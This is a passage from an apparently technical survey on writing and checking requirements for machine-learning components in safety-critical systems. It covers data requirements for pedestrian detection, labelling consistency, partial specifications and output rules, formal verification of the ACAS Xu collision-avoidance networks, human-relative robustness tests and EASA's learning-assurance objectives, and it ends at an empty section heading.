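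The researchers use this to derive fourteen requirements on the data, grouped under four properties that AMLAS also uses in its third stage. Relevance is how well the data match the environment and equipment the model will work with. Completeness is how fully the data cover the conditions that vary in that environment. Accuracy is how closely the labels and measurements match reality, and balance is how the samples are distributed over classes and features. The researchers then compare the requirements with JAAD, a public collection of videos of pedestrians from a driver's viewpoint. The table gives one requirement for each property, with a check of the kind AMLAS suggests.

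| Property | Data requirement | How to check it | Result for JAAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Crossings are of types found on UK roads | Compare the crossing types in the images with a list of UK types | Not met: the videos come from North America and Eastern Europe, and include no pelican crossings |
| Completeness | Images cover a sufficient range of distances from the crossing, up to the distance at which the car must decide | Record the distance for each image and count the images in each band | Not met: most pedestrians are very close to the car |
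| Accuracy | Each box contains the whole pedestrian and is at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest such box | Have experts redraw the boxes on a random sample and compare | Unknown: there is no account of how anyone checked the boxes |
| Balance | Each relevant class and feature has a comparable number of samples | Count the samples for each class and feature | Unknown: the public data give little information on these numbers |

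JAAD also has no images of fog, which is within the ODD, or of people who are running, carrying an umbrella or visibly disabled. A developer with only a test score would learn that the detector misses people, but not which images to collect. The list of data requirements identifies those images, which is the best practical reason to write one.

Gauerhof and colleagues trained a detector on JAAD anyway. Its log-average miss rate (the share of pedestrians missed, averaged over a range of false-alarm settings) was 29% for people more than 50 pixels tall and 47% for those between 50 and 75 pixels. The higher rate fits the shortage of distant pedestrians in the data, but small figures are harder for any detector, so more images of them might not solve the problem.

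The exercise also shows how easily a data requirement can go wrong. The 50-metre figure is based on the assumption that a car at 60 km/h loses about 20 km/h every second when it brakes comfortably, and so stops in three seconds. The car would cover 50 metres in that time at constant speed, but it covers only 25 because it is slowing down. The error is on the safe side, since the other 25 metres leave time to detect and decide, but it also affects the requirement on which distances the images must cover.

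The word "sufficient", which appears in all five completeness requirements, is a bigger problem because nobody can test it. A testable version might require 2,000 images with a pedestrian in each ten-metre band up to 60 metres. Someone would then have to justify that number, and AMLAS requires a report that does so, based on expert review and statistical analysis. But developers can't work out from the safety requirement how many images a network needs to recognise people at 50 metres. They find out by training it, so their first figure will usually be a guess.

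One of the few passes is also doubtful. The researchers require images in the format that the car's own sensors produce, because lenses differ in distortion, corner darkening and colour fringing. They accept JAAD because its resolution is compatible, although resolution is unrelated to these lens effects. They later mention that JAAD's makers used consumer video cameras.

### Equal numbers or natural proportions

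Engineers disagree most about how to balance the classes in a data set. Gauerhof and colleagues want comparable numbers of samples for every class. Paterson and colleagues, in their road-sign example, require an equal number of samples for each sign in the Highway Code. *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* (Picard, Chapdelaine and colleagues, 2020) instead recommends that each class appear in the same proportion as in operation, and that developers justify any difference. Its example is a camera system that reads trackside signals for trains.

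A single data set cannot have both equal numbers of each class and their natural proportions, unless all classes are equally common in service. The obvious solution is to use equal numbers for training, which helps the algorithm learn rare classes, and natural proportions for at least one test set, so that the test score fairly predicts performance in service. A requirement for "balanced data" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which set it applies to.

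The road-sign example also shows developers changing the specification to fit data that did not meet the requirement. There were too few images of the signs that warn of particular kinds of wildlife, so the developers merged these signs into one class. This balanced the counts, but the requirement applied to each sign, and the model could no longer tell one animal warning from another. That hardly matters for a car that has to find stop signs, but in a conventional project, merging the signs would need a formal change to the requirement.

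Another data requirement in the example is that every sign must be one found on UK roads. The images came from Germany, so the developers had to remove those with signs that the UK does not use. The remaining images satisfy the requirement as written, but they show traffic driving on the right, with most signs on the opposite side of the road from where they would be in the UK.

### Separate data for training, testing and verification

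AMLAS requires three data sets. Developers use the development data to train and tune models, and the internal test data to compare them. A model is first tested on the verification data when the developers consider it ready for release. The developers must not know what the verification data contain. If they did, they could add the images that the model got wrong to the training set and find a new model that gets those images right but might still fail on similar ones.

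All three sets must meet the data requirements, but they have different purposes. Development data usually represent normal operation, in which difficult conditions rarely occur together. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a car on an icy road in fog and rain, with its headlights on high beam and another vehicle approaching on the wrong side. Such a case is within the ODD but unlikely to appear in the development data, so the people who collect verification data should look for cases like it as they try to find realistic ways to make the model fail.

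However, a model's score on a verification set full of hard cases does not measure how often the model will fail in ordinary driving. To estimate that, engineers need to either use a second verification set with natural proportions or weight the results for each condition by how often it occurs.

Developers can also lose the separation between training and test data by accident. The railway system processes each image on its own, but the images come from video, in which neighbouring frames are almost identical. If developers divide the frames at random, near-copies of training images end up in the test set and the test score is too high. Picard and colleagues warn against this. Keeping all frames from a journey in the same set would prevent most of this overlap.

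Delseny and colleagues report a dispute in their group over whether the training, validation and test sets must all be representative of operation, or only the test set. The argument for the weaker rule is that only the test results demonstrate compliance. But under that rule, developers would discover a poor training set late and at greater cost, and the project would lose one level of verification. The rule also fits badly with the group's own position that the training data are part of the specification, because exempting them would leave that part unreviewed and rely on the final test to reveal any mistakes.

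### What a label specifies

The labels define the output the component should learn to produce, so the rules for labelling are part of the specification too. In an AMLAS example, the component must locate pedestrians within 50 centimetres, and labellers must record each pedestrian's position as the point of the body closest to the roadway. Without this rule, one labeller might mark the middle of the body and another the feet, and "within 50 centimetres" would have no fixed meaning.

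The limits on box size have a similar purpose. If a box leaves out an outstretched arm, a model can match the box and still misplace the pedestrian by more than the safety requirement allows. If boxes are too large, the car treats free space as occupied. The 10% tolerance is reasonable because, for a person 60 centimetres wide, it comes to 6 centimetres, a small part of the permitted 50. The requirement is unclear about how to label a person whose legs are behind a parked car. "The whole pedestrian" could mean only the visible part, or it could require the labeller to guess where the feet are. For stop signs, Paterson and colleagues settle this by requiring a box around the entire sign even when something hides part of it.

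No set of labelling rules covers every case. In *Revolt*, Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017) note that comprehensive guidelines often take too much work to write, even for concepts that seem simple, and that labellers then decide the uncovered cases differently. Screening out careless labellers does not resolve these disagreements, because the concept itself is ambiguous.

The same person may also label the same item differently on different occasions. In the relabelling experiment mentioned earlier, nine machine-learning experts each changed an average of about 37 labels out of 200, and the change was statistically significant for six of them. Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014), in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, attribute this to "concept evolution", in which people's idea of a category changes as they see more examples. They built a tool that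 lets labellers sort items into groups and tag them while refining the concept, and found that it made labels more consistent.

The experiment does not give an error rate for pedestrian labels, because the topic of a web page is much vaguer than the presence of a person in a street. But the same process can affect unclear cases in pedestrian labelling. A labeller might ignore people on scooters in the first week and include them in the fourth. The data set would then contain two versions of one requirement, with nothing to show which images follow which version.

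A common check is to give the same images to several people and measure their agreement. The simple percentage can mislead when pedestrians are rare. Suppose two people each find pedestrians in 200 of 10,000 images, but only 150 of those images are the same (again, the numbers are invented). They disagree on 100 images, so their agreement is 99%, although each rejects a quarter of the other's pedestrians. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

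κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two people who each marked 2% of the images at random would agree on about 96.1% of them (0.02² + 0.98²). Kappa is then (0.990 − 0.961) / (1 − 0.961), or about 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. A data requirement could set a minimum kappa, preferably for each condition separately, because agreement in daylight is weak evidence of agreement in fog.

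Labellers can all agree and still be wrong, since they may all overlook the same dark figure. How they settle disagreements also matters. AMLAS cites a study in which three retinal specialists labelled eye images. The same model had 30% fewer errors when the researchers replaced majority-vote labels with labels from adjudication, in which the specialists resolved their differences. A project that settles disagreements only by majority vote could spend months improving a model whose errors come partly from its labels.

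### Behaviour between the examples

Between the examples, the specification depends on how the model generalises, and the National Academies committee could only assume that it does so smoothly. Delseny and colleagues calculate how little theory can guarantee here. A classical result limits the gap δ between a model's error on its data and its error in operation:

δ ≤ C₁√(VC/N) + C₂√(log(1/ε)/N)

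N is the number of training examples, VC measures the complexity of the model, ε is the accepted probability that the limit does not hold, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. For a deep network with a VC of 100,000 to have a gap of at most 0.00001, N must be about 10¹⁵. A person labelling one image per second would need over 30 million years to label them all.

The formula covers the worst case, and researchers have proved tighter limits for some models, so networks trained on a million images may still perform well despite the figure. Developers have to measure their performance on unseen images, because the data set does not determine it. The formula also assumes that operation produces the same mix of inputs as the data, so no number of examples from JAAD would guarantee performance on people with umbrellas.

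Data can also specify things that nobody intended. Picard and colleagues apply an aviation principle called innocuity, under which a data set must specify nothing beyond the intended function unless developers show that the addition is harmless. An unwanted pattern in a million images is much harder for a reviewer to notice than an unwanted sentence in a document, especially if the pattern consists of something missing. AMLAS describes a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure. Its reported accuracy was excellent, but 93.6% of the patients in its training data were men. Nobody had written a requirement that would have prevented the model from working less well for women. *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (2019) describes a client organisation whose staff had entered data just to satisfy their incentive system, so a model could have learned the incentives instead of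 the work.

Picard and colleagues require developers to validate every input-output pair against the specification before training. If the data set were the whole specification, they would have nothing to validate it against, and every label would be correct by definition. Engineers can call a label wrong only because they have some other statement, even an incomplete one, of what the component should do.

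### Complete compared with what?

Checking completeness also requires an outside reference. Aviation has long certified databases, such as those for navigation, whose completeness is easy to define. A database might have to contain every runway and taxiway at every airport in France, and an inspector can check it against a list, but no such list exists for images of streets.

Mattioli and colleagues derive a substitute from the ODD. Engineers turn its conditions into attributes, label each sample with them and look for combinations with no samples. The number of combinations grows quickly as attributes are added. In an example from AMLAS, 43 classes of road sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of obstruction make 16,856 combinations. Hawkins and colleagues accept that most projects cannot collect samples for every combination, and require developers to identify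 the gaps and explain why they are tolerable.

Choosing the attributes is the larger difficulty. The railway system is required to work day and night, so light level is clearly one of them, but the requirement omits most of the conditions that could matter. Train drivers know that speed and changes in contrast make signals harder to read. Temperature makes no difference to a driver but might affect an algorithm. Developers may not have chosen the algorithm when they specify the data, so they cannot yet know which attributes will affect it. Picard and colleagues therefore advise refining the data specification together with the model.

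To avoid relying on intuition, they follow the light from the signal lamp to the camera sensor and ask what could alter the image along the way. They list factors such as rain, camera vibration and the tilt of the track, which changes the angle of the signal in the picture. This is better than brainstorming, and another team could repeat it. However, it covers only how an image forms, not the variety of things in it. For a pedestrian detector, the same analysis would identify rain and vibration but would miss the need to include people in wheelchairs.

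The team writes a verification procedure for each data requirement before anyone collects data, because a check may need information that the camera does not record. One example is the sun's elevation, which affects shadows and glare. A program calculates it from the position and time of each image, then counts the images in each range of elevations. The data pass if the count in each range differs from the specified distribution by no more than 10%.

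This check is close to an ordinary software test and, like many such tests, it is ambiguous. If 10% means ten percentage points, a range that should hold 5% of the images could be empty and still pass, and low sun might be such a range. The check also ignores whether the train was heading towards the sun. If developers check each attribute separately, they can meet the targets for low sun and for wet track without a single image that has both.

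A specified distribution must also match reality. Delseny and colleagues point out that engineers can't show that a sample is representative unless they know how conditions are distributed in operation. They consider this more manageable for breast-cancer screening, where nearly 90,000 mammograms in one data set show the same part of the body under controlled conditions, and the main causes of variation, such as age and genetics, are known. They consider it futile for video of open streets unless engineers severely restrict the ODD.

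## Specifying only part of the behaviour

No data set can represent every street, but some statements are true on every street. A traffic light does not move, and a pedestrian is still a pedestrian in the snow. Salay and Czarnecki argued in their 2018 review of ISO 26262, and again in 2019, that engineers should state such facts formally and use them throughout development, even though nobody can fully define "pedestrian".

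They call the result a partial specification, meaning a constraint, in a formal language, that every input-output pair of the component must satisfy. It allows at least one output for each legal input, whereas a complete specification allows exactly one. Where it allows several, training determines which one the component produces.

### Kinds of property, and where they help

| Kind of property | Example for a pedestrian detector |
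|---|---|
| Sufficient condition | An upright object with a head, a torso, two arms and two legs is a pedestrian |
| Necessary condition | A pedestrian is less than 8 feet tall |
| Invariant: a change to the input that leaves the output the same | Moving the picture one pixel to the right does not change whether it contains a pedestrian |
| Equivariant: a change to the input that changes the output in a known way | Moving the picture one pixel to the right moves the box around the pedestrian by one pixel |
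| Probabilistic constraint | The heights of detected pedestrians follow a known distribution |
| Constraint from context | A figure in a shop window is not a pedestrian, because it may be a mannequin |

Some of these properties are less exact than they look. "Leg" and "torso" are as hard to define in pixels as "pedestrian" is, which Salay and Czarnecki call the grounding problem. The invariant in the table has the same problem, even though shifting an image is simple arithmetic. Taken literally, the invariant is false, because if one shift never changes the answer, then a thousand shifts don't either, and by then the pedestrian has left the picture. The rule needs a precondition that the pedestrian is still in view, so it still depends on defining "pedestrian".

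With that precondition, the shift rule can help at every stage. When developers collect data, they can shift existing images to make new examples. They can choose a convolutional network, which already has much of the property because it applies the same filters at every position. During training, they can add a penalty when the model's answer changes after a shift. They can then test the finished model for the property or prove that it holds. In operation, a monitor can compare the model's answers for an image and a shifted copy.

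Barzamini, Rahimi and colleagues (2022) use a partial specification to improve the data. They look for attributes that commonly accompany the concept "pedestrian", such as a wheelchair, and add images with those attributes to the data set. This would help with gaps like the absence of visibly disabled pedestrians in JAAD.

### Rules about the outputs

Eleonora Giunchiglia of Imperial College London leads a research programme on rules that a model's outputs must obey. Giunchiglia (2026) argues in *Can Requirements Make Machine Learning Safer?* that requirements should shape what a model learns from the start and also be used to evaluate it afterwards.

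The main driving example comes from *Machine Learning with Requirements*, by Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues. It uses ROAD-R, a set of 22 street videos in which people labelled each road user or object with its type, actions and location. ROAD-R has 41 labels and 243 logical rules about which combinations are possible. Researchers trained six types of model on the videos. Each model gave every label a score between 0 and 1 and output the labels that scored above a threshold. Whatever the threshold, at least 89% of the predictions broke at least one rule. One model labelled a traffic light red, then labelled it both red and green in the next frame.

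The training labels also broke some of the rules, for example by marking a vehicle as both incoming and outgoing. Giunchiglia and colleagues suggest that labelling tools should offer only permitted combinations of labels, which would prevent such errors with little effort.

High accuracy does not ensure that a model satisfies the rules. The same researchers trained models to predict a person's risk of developing diabetes within one year, two years and so on up to ten. The risk must rise with the length of the period, since anyone who develops diabetes within two years has also done so within three. The neural networks violated this rule at least once for over 99% of patients. Random forests, a simpler type of model, violated it for about 20%, although they had the lowest score on the performance measure.

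One way to teach a model a rule is to add a term to the loss function. A common version penalises the model according to the probability that its outputs obey the rule:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × (−ln P(rule holds))

Here λ sets how heavily the penalty counts in training. Suppose a model assigns one traffic light a probability of 0.8 for "red" and 0.6 for "green" (the numbers are invented). If the two are independent, the probability that both are true is 0.48, so the rule holds with probability 0.52 and the penalty is 0.65. If training lowers "green" to 0.1, the penalty falls to 0.08. Calculating the penalty doesn't require the correct label, so developers can also apply it to unlabelled images. But training balances the penalty against the ordinary loss, and the model can still break the rule on a new image.

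An output layer can make violations impossible. *CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) describes such a layer for models whose outputs each select one value from a list. The layer processes the outputs in an order the user chooses. For example, the rule might be that traffic lights do not move, and the user might put object type first. If the model's best guess for the type is a traffic light, the rule permits only "stationary" as the motion. But the model might give 0.5 to "moving away", 0.3 to "stationary" and 0.2 to "approaching". The layer then averages the first two values and separates them by a tiny margin, here 0.01. "Stationary" becomes 0.405 and "moving away" becomes 0.395, so the output is a stationary traffic light.

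Rules can combine to leave no permitted value for an output. For example, if traffic lights must be stationary and anything overtaking must be moving, an overtaking traffic light has no permitted motion. A compilation step finds such conflicts before the system runs and prevents them by adding rules for the earlier outputs, in this case that a traffic light cannot overtake.

The order of the outputs can determine whether the answer is right, even though the result obeys the rule in either order. If the object is really a car driving away, the layer has replaced a correct motion with a wrong one. If motion had come first, the layer would have kept "moving away" and replaced "traffic light" with the next most likely type, perhaps "car".

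Konathala and colleagues tested the layer on puzzles and pathfinding, not on driving. On maps of 30 by 30 squares, it always produced a valid path, while approximate methods did so in less than 7% of cases and exact methods timed out. On Sudoku, it solved 66% of boards, compared with 25% for the best scalable alternative. The layer guarantees that its outputs obey the rules, so the boards it got wrong, about a third, were still legal.

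In *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity*, Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt (2026) got better results on artificial tasks with a solver than with such layers. The solver replaces the finished output with the nearest one that obeys the rules, which for yes-or-no labels is the one that changes the fewest labels. In the traffic-light example, removing "red" tells the car to go and removing "green" tells it to stop, but the two changes are equally small. The rules allow either, so engineers would need to add a requirement, based on the hazard, that an ambiguous light counts as red.

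Buleshnyi and colleagues also found that a model with no built-in rules could learn them from the data. On tasks with yes-or-no outputs, it had the best accuracy and almost no violations. However, all its training examples obeyed the rules, which is not true of ROAD-R.

### Proofs about a collision-avoidance network

The rules above limit which outputs can occur together. Engineers can also specify how the output must depend on the input and, for a small network, prove that it does so for every input in a given range. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers calculated the best advice for a large grid of situations and stored it in a table of about 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for an aircraft's computer. Researchers then trained 45 small networks, totalling about 3 megabytes, to imitate the table.

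Each network has five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which network is used. The network scores five possible pieces of advice, "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right, and the system selects the one with the lowest score.

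In 2017, Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues published a solver called Reluplex and used it to check ten properties of these networks. One property requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed limit when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Another requires that the advice not be "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is close, directly ahead and flying towards this one. Each property gives ranges for the inputs and an inequality the scores must satisfy.

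The solver searches for an input within the ranges that violates the inequality. Each unit outputs its input if that is positive (the unit is "on") and zero otherwise (the unit is "off"). Once the solver fixes each unit as on or off, the network becomes a set of linear equations, and a standard method can find a violation or show that none exists. However, each network has 300 units, which gives about 10⁹⁰ combinations. Reluplex fixes a unit only when it has to, and so rules out huge numbers of combinations at once. If it finds no violation, the property is proved for every input in the ranges, including those between the points of the table. Katz and colleagues proved several properties and found counterexamples to others.

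*A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) covers a wider range of techniques. One of them, abstract interpretation, calculates limits on a program's behaviour without following every case exactly. Suppose two units always output the same number as each other, between 0 and 1, so their difference is always 0. An analysis that tracks only the range of each unit will conclude that the difference could be anywhere from −1 to 1, and may raise a false alarm. The method is faster because it ignores such relationships, and any property it proves is true.

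A proof also depends on how it represents arithmetic. Urban and Miné note that some tools model arithmetic with exact real numbers, while computers round them. A property that holds by a narrow margin in the proof could therefore fail on the aircraft.

ACAS Xu is an unusually favourable case for these methods. The table gives the intended answer at every grid point, so developers can measure exactly how well the networks imitate it and use proofs to cover the inputs between grid points. However, a network that imitates the table perfectly will also repeat any errors in it. The inputs also have a physical meaning, so "directly ahead" is a range of angles. In image models, no range of pixel values corresponds to "a pedestrian ahead", so developers usually start from a photograph whose content is known and specify which changes to it must not affect the answer.

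### As robust as a person

It is difficult to decide how large those changes may be. Proofs about image models usually cover changes that people can hardly see, but frost on a lens or a badly focused camera changes an image far more. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) proposes using human performance to set the limit. If a change does not affect people's ability to recognise an object, it should not affect the model's either.

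They needed a measure of change that works for any kind of distortion. The settings of an image-editing program are unsuitable, because the same increase in brightness can reveal a car in a dark picture and hide one in a bright picture. They instead use visual information fidelity (VIF), an existing measure that estimates how much of the visible information in the original survives. The visual change is then

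Δv = 1 − VIF

or zero if the change is invisible or improves the image. A value of 1 means that no visual information is left.

Hu and colleagues chose distortions that matter for safety using CV-HAZOP, a checklist of things that can go wrong in computer vision, built on the same guideword method as HAZOP. They tested eight distortions, including frost, blur and noise, on about 2,000 people recruited online. Participants saw each image for a fifth of a second and had to decide whether it contained a car. The researchers then sorted the images by how much the distortion had visibly changed them, and used a statistical test to find how much change made people less accurate than they were on the original images.

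For frost, that point was 0.84, so the model's accuracy on images with frost up to Δv = 0.84 must be at least as high as on the originals. A second requirement, for consistency, is that up to Δv = 0.91 the model must give the same answer before and after frost is added as often as it does for barely altered images. Developers can check consistency on unlabelled images.

The thresholds apply only to similar images and the same task, so a manufacturer would have to repeat the experiment with images from its own cameras. The frost threshold of 0.61, for example, is the level at which people's accuracy began to fall on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small pictures.

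None of the 13 models that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. For some models, this is weak evidence of a problem. ResNet50 was 0.45 percentage points less accurate on noisy images than on the originals, and the test added a 1.0-point margin to that drop to allow for uncertainty. To pass with that margin, ResNet50 would have had to be a full point more accurate on noisy images than on the originals, which was impossible because it was already right on 99.5% of the originals. The failures on CIFAR-10 are more convincing, because frost lowered the models' accuracy by 1.9 to 5.3 points.

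*Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) is a larger study and gives stronger evidence of a gap between people and models. It compared 21 networks with 7,718 people on 14 distortions, ranging from no change to complete loss of the image. No network matched human accuracy over the whole range, and the gap was largest for blur. A few networks did slightly better than people at certain levels of distortion, such as very heavy noise.

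Much of the gap may come from the training data. When Shen and colleagues briefly retrained a standard network on about 12,000 images, its average accuracy over the full range of frost rose from 43% to 58%. They also found that people handled four kinds of noise equally well, but most networks handled some kinds better than others. Developers can therefore reuse human results across these kinds of noise, but they need to test the model on each one.

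An inaccurate model can satisfy this requirement, because it compares the model's accuracy on distorted images only with its own accuracy on clear ones. In an illustration by Hu and colleagues, a network that gets only a third of the original images right satisfies the requirement because it also gets a third of the brightened ones right. Engineers therefore also need a performance requirement, as AMLAS requires.

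The short viewing time, which was meant to make the comparison with machines fair, may also make the requirement too lenient. A driver who looks at the road for a second may recognise a car through worse frost than someone who sees the car for a fifth of a second. VIF works only for changes to the pixels, such as noise or blur, so it cannot be used to set limits for cases where a pedestrian turns sideways or is half hidden by a van.

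These experiments covered only classification, in which the model gives one answer for the whole image. *DecompoVision* (Hu, Marsso and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to object detection by dividing the task into subtasks, such as placing a box around an object and naming it, with separate requirements for each. This is closer to what driving requires, because a model can recognise a pedestrian but get their position wrong.

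### What the properties leave open

A detector that never reports anything satisfies most of these properties. Its output does not change when the picture shifts, it never labels a light both red and green, and it is as accurate in frost as in clear weather. A useless network can also satisfy properties that have been formally proved. For example, a network that always advised a strong left turn could satisfy both ACAS Xu properties described above, given suitable fixed scores. Other properties in the set rule out this network, but engineers have to think of them.

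Supporters of partial specifications don't claim that they are enough. They usually argue that statistical tests measure the remaining errors and runtime monitors catch some of them in operation. For example, *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* proposes checking that an object's class stays the same from one video frame to the next. This check would catch a pedestrian briefly misclassified as a signpost, but not one whom the model never detects.

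Statistical tests can cover that case, but partial specifications do little to reduce the testing needed. A developer who has to show that a detector misses very few pedestrians needs just as many test images if the detector also obeys all 243 rules of ROAD-R, because those rules exclude other errors. Rules are most useful when breaking them is itself dangerous, as when a collision-avoidance system reports no conflict with an aircraft directly ahead. For a pedestrian detector, the dangerous error is usually a miss, and no one can write a rule that excludes misses.

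Salay and Czarnecki suggest using a partial specification to reduce misses. When the detector is unsure about an object, the car can fall back on the necessary condition and treat anything less than 8 feet tall as a pedestrian. This will cause some needless caution around bins and bushes, which is acceptable if the detector is rarely unsure. The fallback requires another sensor or program to find the object and measure its height, and it does not help when the detector is confident and wrong.

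## Assuring the learning process or evaluating the finished model

If rules about a model's outputs cannot exclude a missed pedestrian or runway, a regulator needs another reason to accept the model. It can examine how the developers produced the model or measure what the finished model does. Aviation regulators do both, but they disagree about where the requirements should apply. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) organises its approach around the learning process. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is concerned that a process can receive more attention than the model that will fly, and expects applicants to write requirements on that model's measurable characteristics.

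Conventional assurance relies on tracing code to requirements, but a neural network's weights cannot be traced this way. In a paper that Aviation Today (2021) quoted, EASA therefore shifted assurance to the correctness and representativeness of the data and to "the learning and its verification". EASA calls this learning assurance: planned activities that give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. The component should then meet its requirements at a specified level of performance and handle new or slightly disturbed inputs.

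EASA's concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (second issue, March 2024) gives the details. It gives applicants early notice of what EASA expects to require, but it is not a regulation. It sets 46 objectives for the main development steps of an ML component, or "AI/ML constituent", and suggests ways to meet most of them. The levels in its title describe the role of the human: a Level 1 system assists a person, and a Level 2 system works in a team with one. They are unrelated to the design assurance levels A to E.

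### The W-shaped process

EASA arranges the work in the shape of a W. The first downward stroke runs from the constituent's requirements, through the data, to the training of the model. On the first upward stroke, engineers verify the trained model. On the second downward stroke, they convert the model into software or hardware for the aircraft, and on the second upward stroke, they test that version and return to the original requirements. Conventional development methods still apply at the top of the W.

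| Step | Objective | What the applicant should do, in EASA's words |
|---|---|---|
| Constituent requirements | DA-02 | Capture "safety requirements allocated to the AI/ML constituent (e.g. performance, reliability, resilience)" |
| Data requirements | DA-04 | "capture the DQRs for all data required for training, testing, and verification" (DQRs are data quality requirements) |
| Data management | DM-01 | "collect data in accordance with the defined ODD" |
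| Learning requirements | LM-02 | "capture the requirements pertaining to the learning management and training processes" |
| Generalisation | LM-04 | "provide quantifiable generalisation bounds" |
| Training | LM-07 | "provide evidence of the reproducibility of the model training process" |
| Verification of the trained model | LM-10 | "perform requirements-based verification of the trained model behaviour" |
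| Implementation | IMP-06 | Verify that any transformation "has not adversely altered the defined model properties" |
| Completeness check | LM-16 | "confirm that the trained model verification activities are complete" |

One example is a camera system that shows a pilot where the runway is. Visual landing guidance is one of EASA's use cases, but the details here are invented. System engineers require the constituent to locate the near end of the runway from 3 kilometres away, within a stated error. Under DA-02 they also record requirements for its interfaces, for detecting inputs outside the ODD and for storing data that accident investigators might need. Under DA-03 they define the constituent's ODD, which may be narrower than the conditions in which the whole system operates.

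Later decisions create further requirements that nobody at system level asked for, which aviation engineers call derived requirements. For example, the team may shrink every image to 512 pixels across so that the network runs fast enough, but this could affect safety by leaving a distant runway only a few pixels wide. Objectives DA-08 and DA-09 therefore require the applicant to send every derived requirement back to the system engineers and the safety assessment. This is one of the most useful parts of the framework, because data scientists make many such choices without thinking of them as requirements.

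The team then collects, labels and divides the data, and checks them against requirements for properties such as accuracy and representativeness. It must be able to reproduce each operation on the data. EASA's test set corresponds to the verification data in AMLAS. For safety-related applications, the test set should share no data points with the training and validation sets, though EASA might accept some overlap for applications of low criticality. Allowing overlap seems a poor way to save effort, since shared data points inflate the score used in the safety assessment.

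Before training, LM-02 requires the team to specify the model type, the learning algorithm, the loss function and its link to the performance measures, the acceptable robustness levels, and the expected performance on each data set. The applicant sets most of these levels. EASA says only that they generally depend on the use case. The applicant must also confirm that the system cannot keep learning after deployment (online learning), which EASA does not accept at this stage.

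### A bound that theory cannot yet supply

LM-04 is the most ambitious objective. Its generalisation bounds limit the gap between a model's error in development and in operation, and EASA gives a version of the classical formula in the French white paper:

gap < √[(d·log(2N/d) + log(1/δ)) / N]

N is again the number of training examples, d is the model complexity that the white paper calls VC, and δ is now the accepted probability that the bound fails. With a million examples, a complexity of 100,000 and a δ of 1%, the gap is about 0.55. A model that was wrong on 1% of its training images could be wrong on 56% of images in service without breaking the bound, so the bound is useless here. EASA accepts that such bounds are often too loose for large networks unless there is an unreasonable amount of data.

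It suggests using test results in the meantime. If the test images are independent of each other and of the training, and come from the same mix of conditions as operation, a standard result (Hoeffding's inequality) replaces the complexity of the model with the size of the test set:

gap < √[log(1/δ) / (2N)]

Here N is the number of test images. With 10,000 images and the same δ, the gap is about 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points. In practice, developers can therefore meet EASA's central objective for learning by evaluating the trained model on enough unseen data. The bound still depends on the process, because someone has to know that the images were unseen and representative.

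### Training, then checking

During training, the team records how the error falls and how the model performs on the validation data (LM-05). It must also analyse whether the learning algorithm is stable (LM-11), for instance by replacing some training examples or starting from different random weights and comparing the resulting models.

The team then measures the trained model's performance on the test data and sends the result to the safety assessment (LM-09). The team also checks that small fluctuations in the input, such as sensor noise, do not disrupt the output anywhere in the ODD (LM-12), and tests the model in adverse conditions, including snow and fog, inputs from outside the ODD, and "adversarial" inputs designed to cause an error (LM-13). EASA considers formal methods promising for these checks, but they currently appear limited to small regions around particular inputs.

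If the model fails, the developers can go back to the data or the training settings. EASA warns that this may invalidate the test set, so the developers may need a new one.

### From the trained model to the aircraft

Developers usually train the model on a more powerful computer than the aircraft carries. Engineers therefore freeze the trained model, remove everything needed only for training, convert what remains to another format and adapt it to the aircraft's hardware. EASA calls the result the inference model. The second half of the W is meant to show that the inference model performs as the trained model did.

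Pruning, which removes weights, and quantisation, which stores numbers at lower precision, could alter the model's answers. EASA sends such changes back to the learning stage for verification. Changes that preserve the model's behaviour may be made during implementation, and EASA lists a switch to fixed-point arithmetic as an example. But that switch usually involves quantisation, so it could belong to either category. In practice, the decision depends on the tolerances the team has set, under IMP-01, for differences between the two models' outputs.

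The trained model and the inference model can make different decisions even when their scores agree within a small tolerance. Suppose the system reports a runway when the model's score exceeds 0.5. If the trained model gives 0.501 and the inference model gives 0.499, only the trained model reports a runway. Engineers therefore need to compare decisions as well as scores. EASA requires them to repeat the performance test on the inference model with the same test data (IMP-08) and to repeat the stability and robustness checks (IMP-09 and IMP-10). They must then test the model inside its constituent, on the target hardware and with representative sensors (IMP-11).

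EASA's existing hardware guidance covers several kinds of programmable and custom chip, but not the peculiarities of graphics processors, whose timing can be hard to predict. Graphics processors will need their own guidance.

Under the last three objectives, engineers confirm that the data sets suited the ODD (DM-08) and that the verification of the trained model (LM-16) and of the constituent (IMP-12) was complete. EASA suggests evaluating performance for all pairs of ODD parameters. With ten parameters divided into five ranges each, this means 1,125 pairs of ranges, compared with almost 10 million full combinations. However, a team could cover fog at dusk, dusk with a wet runway, and fog with a wet runway, and still have no image that combines all three. DM-08 also calls for coverage of the whole ODD, which *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based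 Systems* (2026) describes as a significant engineering hurdle when there are many parameters.

*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) makes the more general criticism that EASA does not specify which tools and processes to use, leaving open how to achieve its objectives. This allows for new methods, but two applicants could offer very different evidence for the same objective, and neither would know in advance whether its evidence was enough.

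### Proposed rules and an unfinished standard

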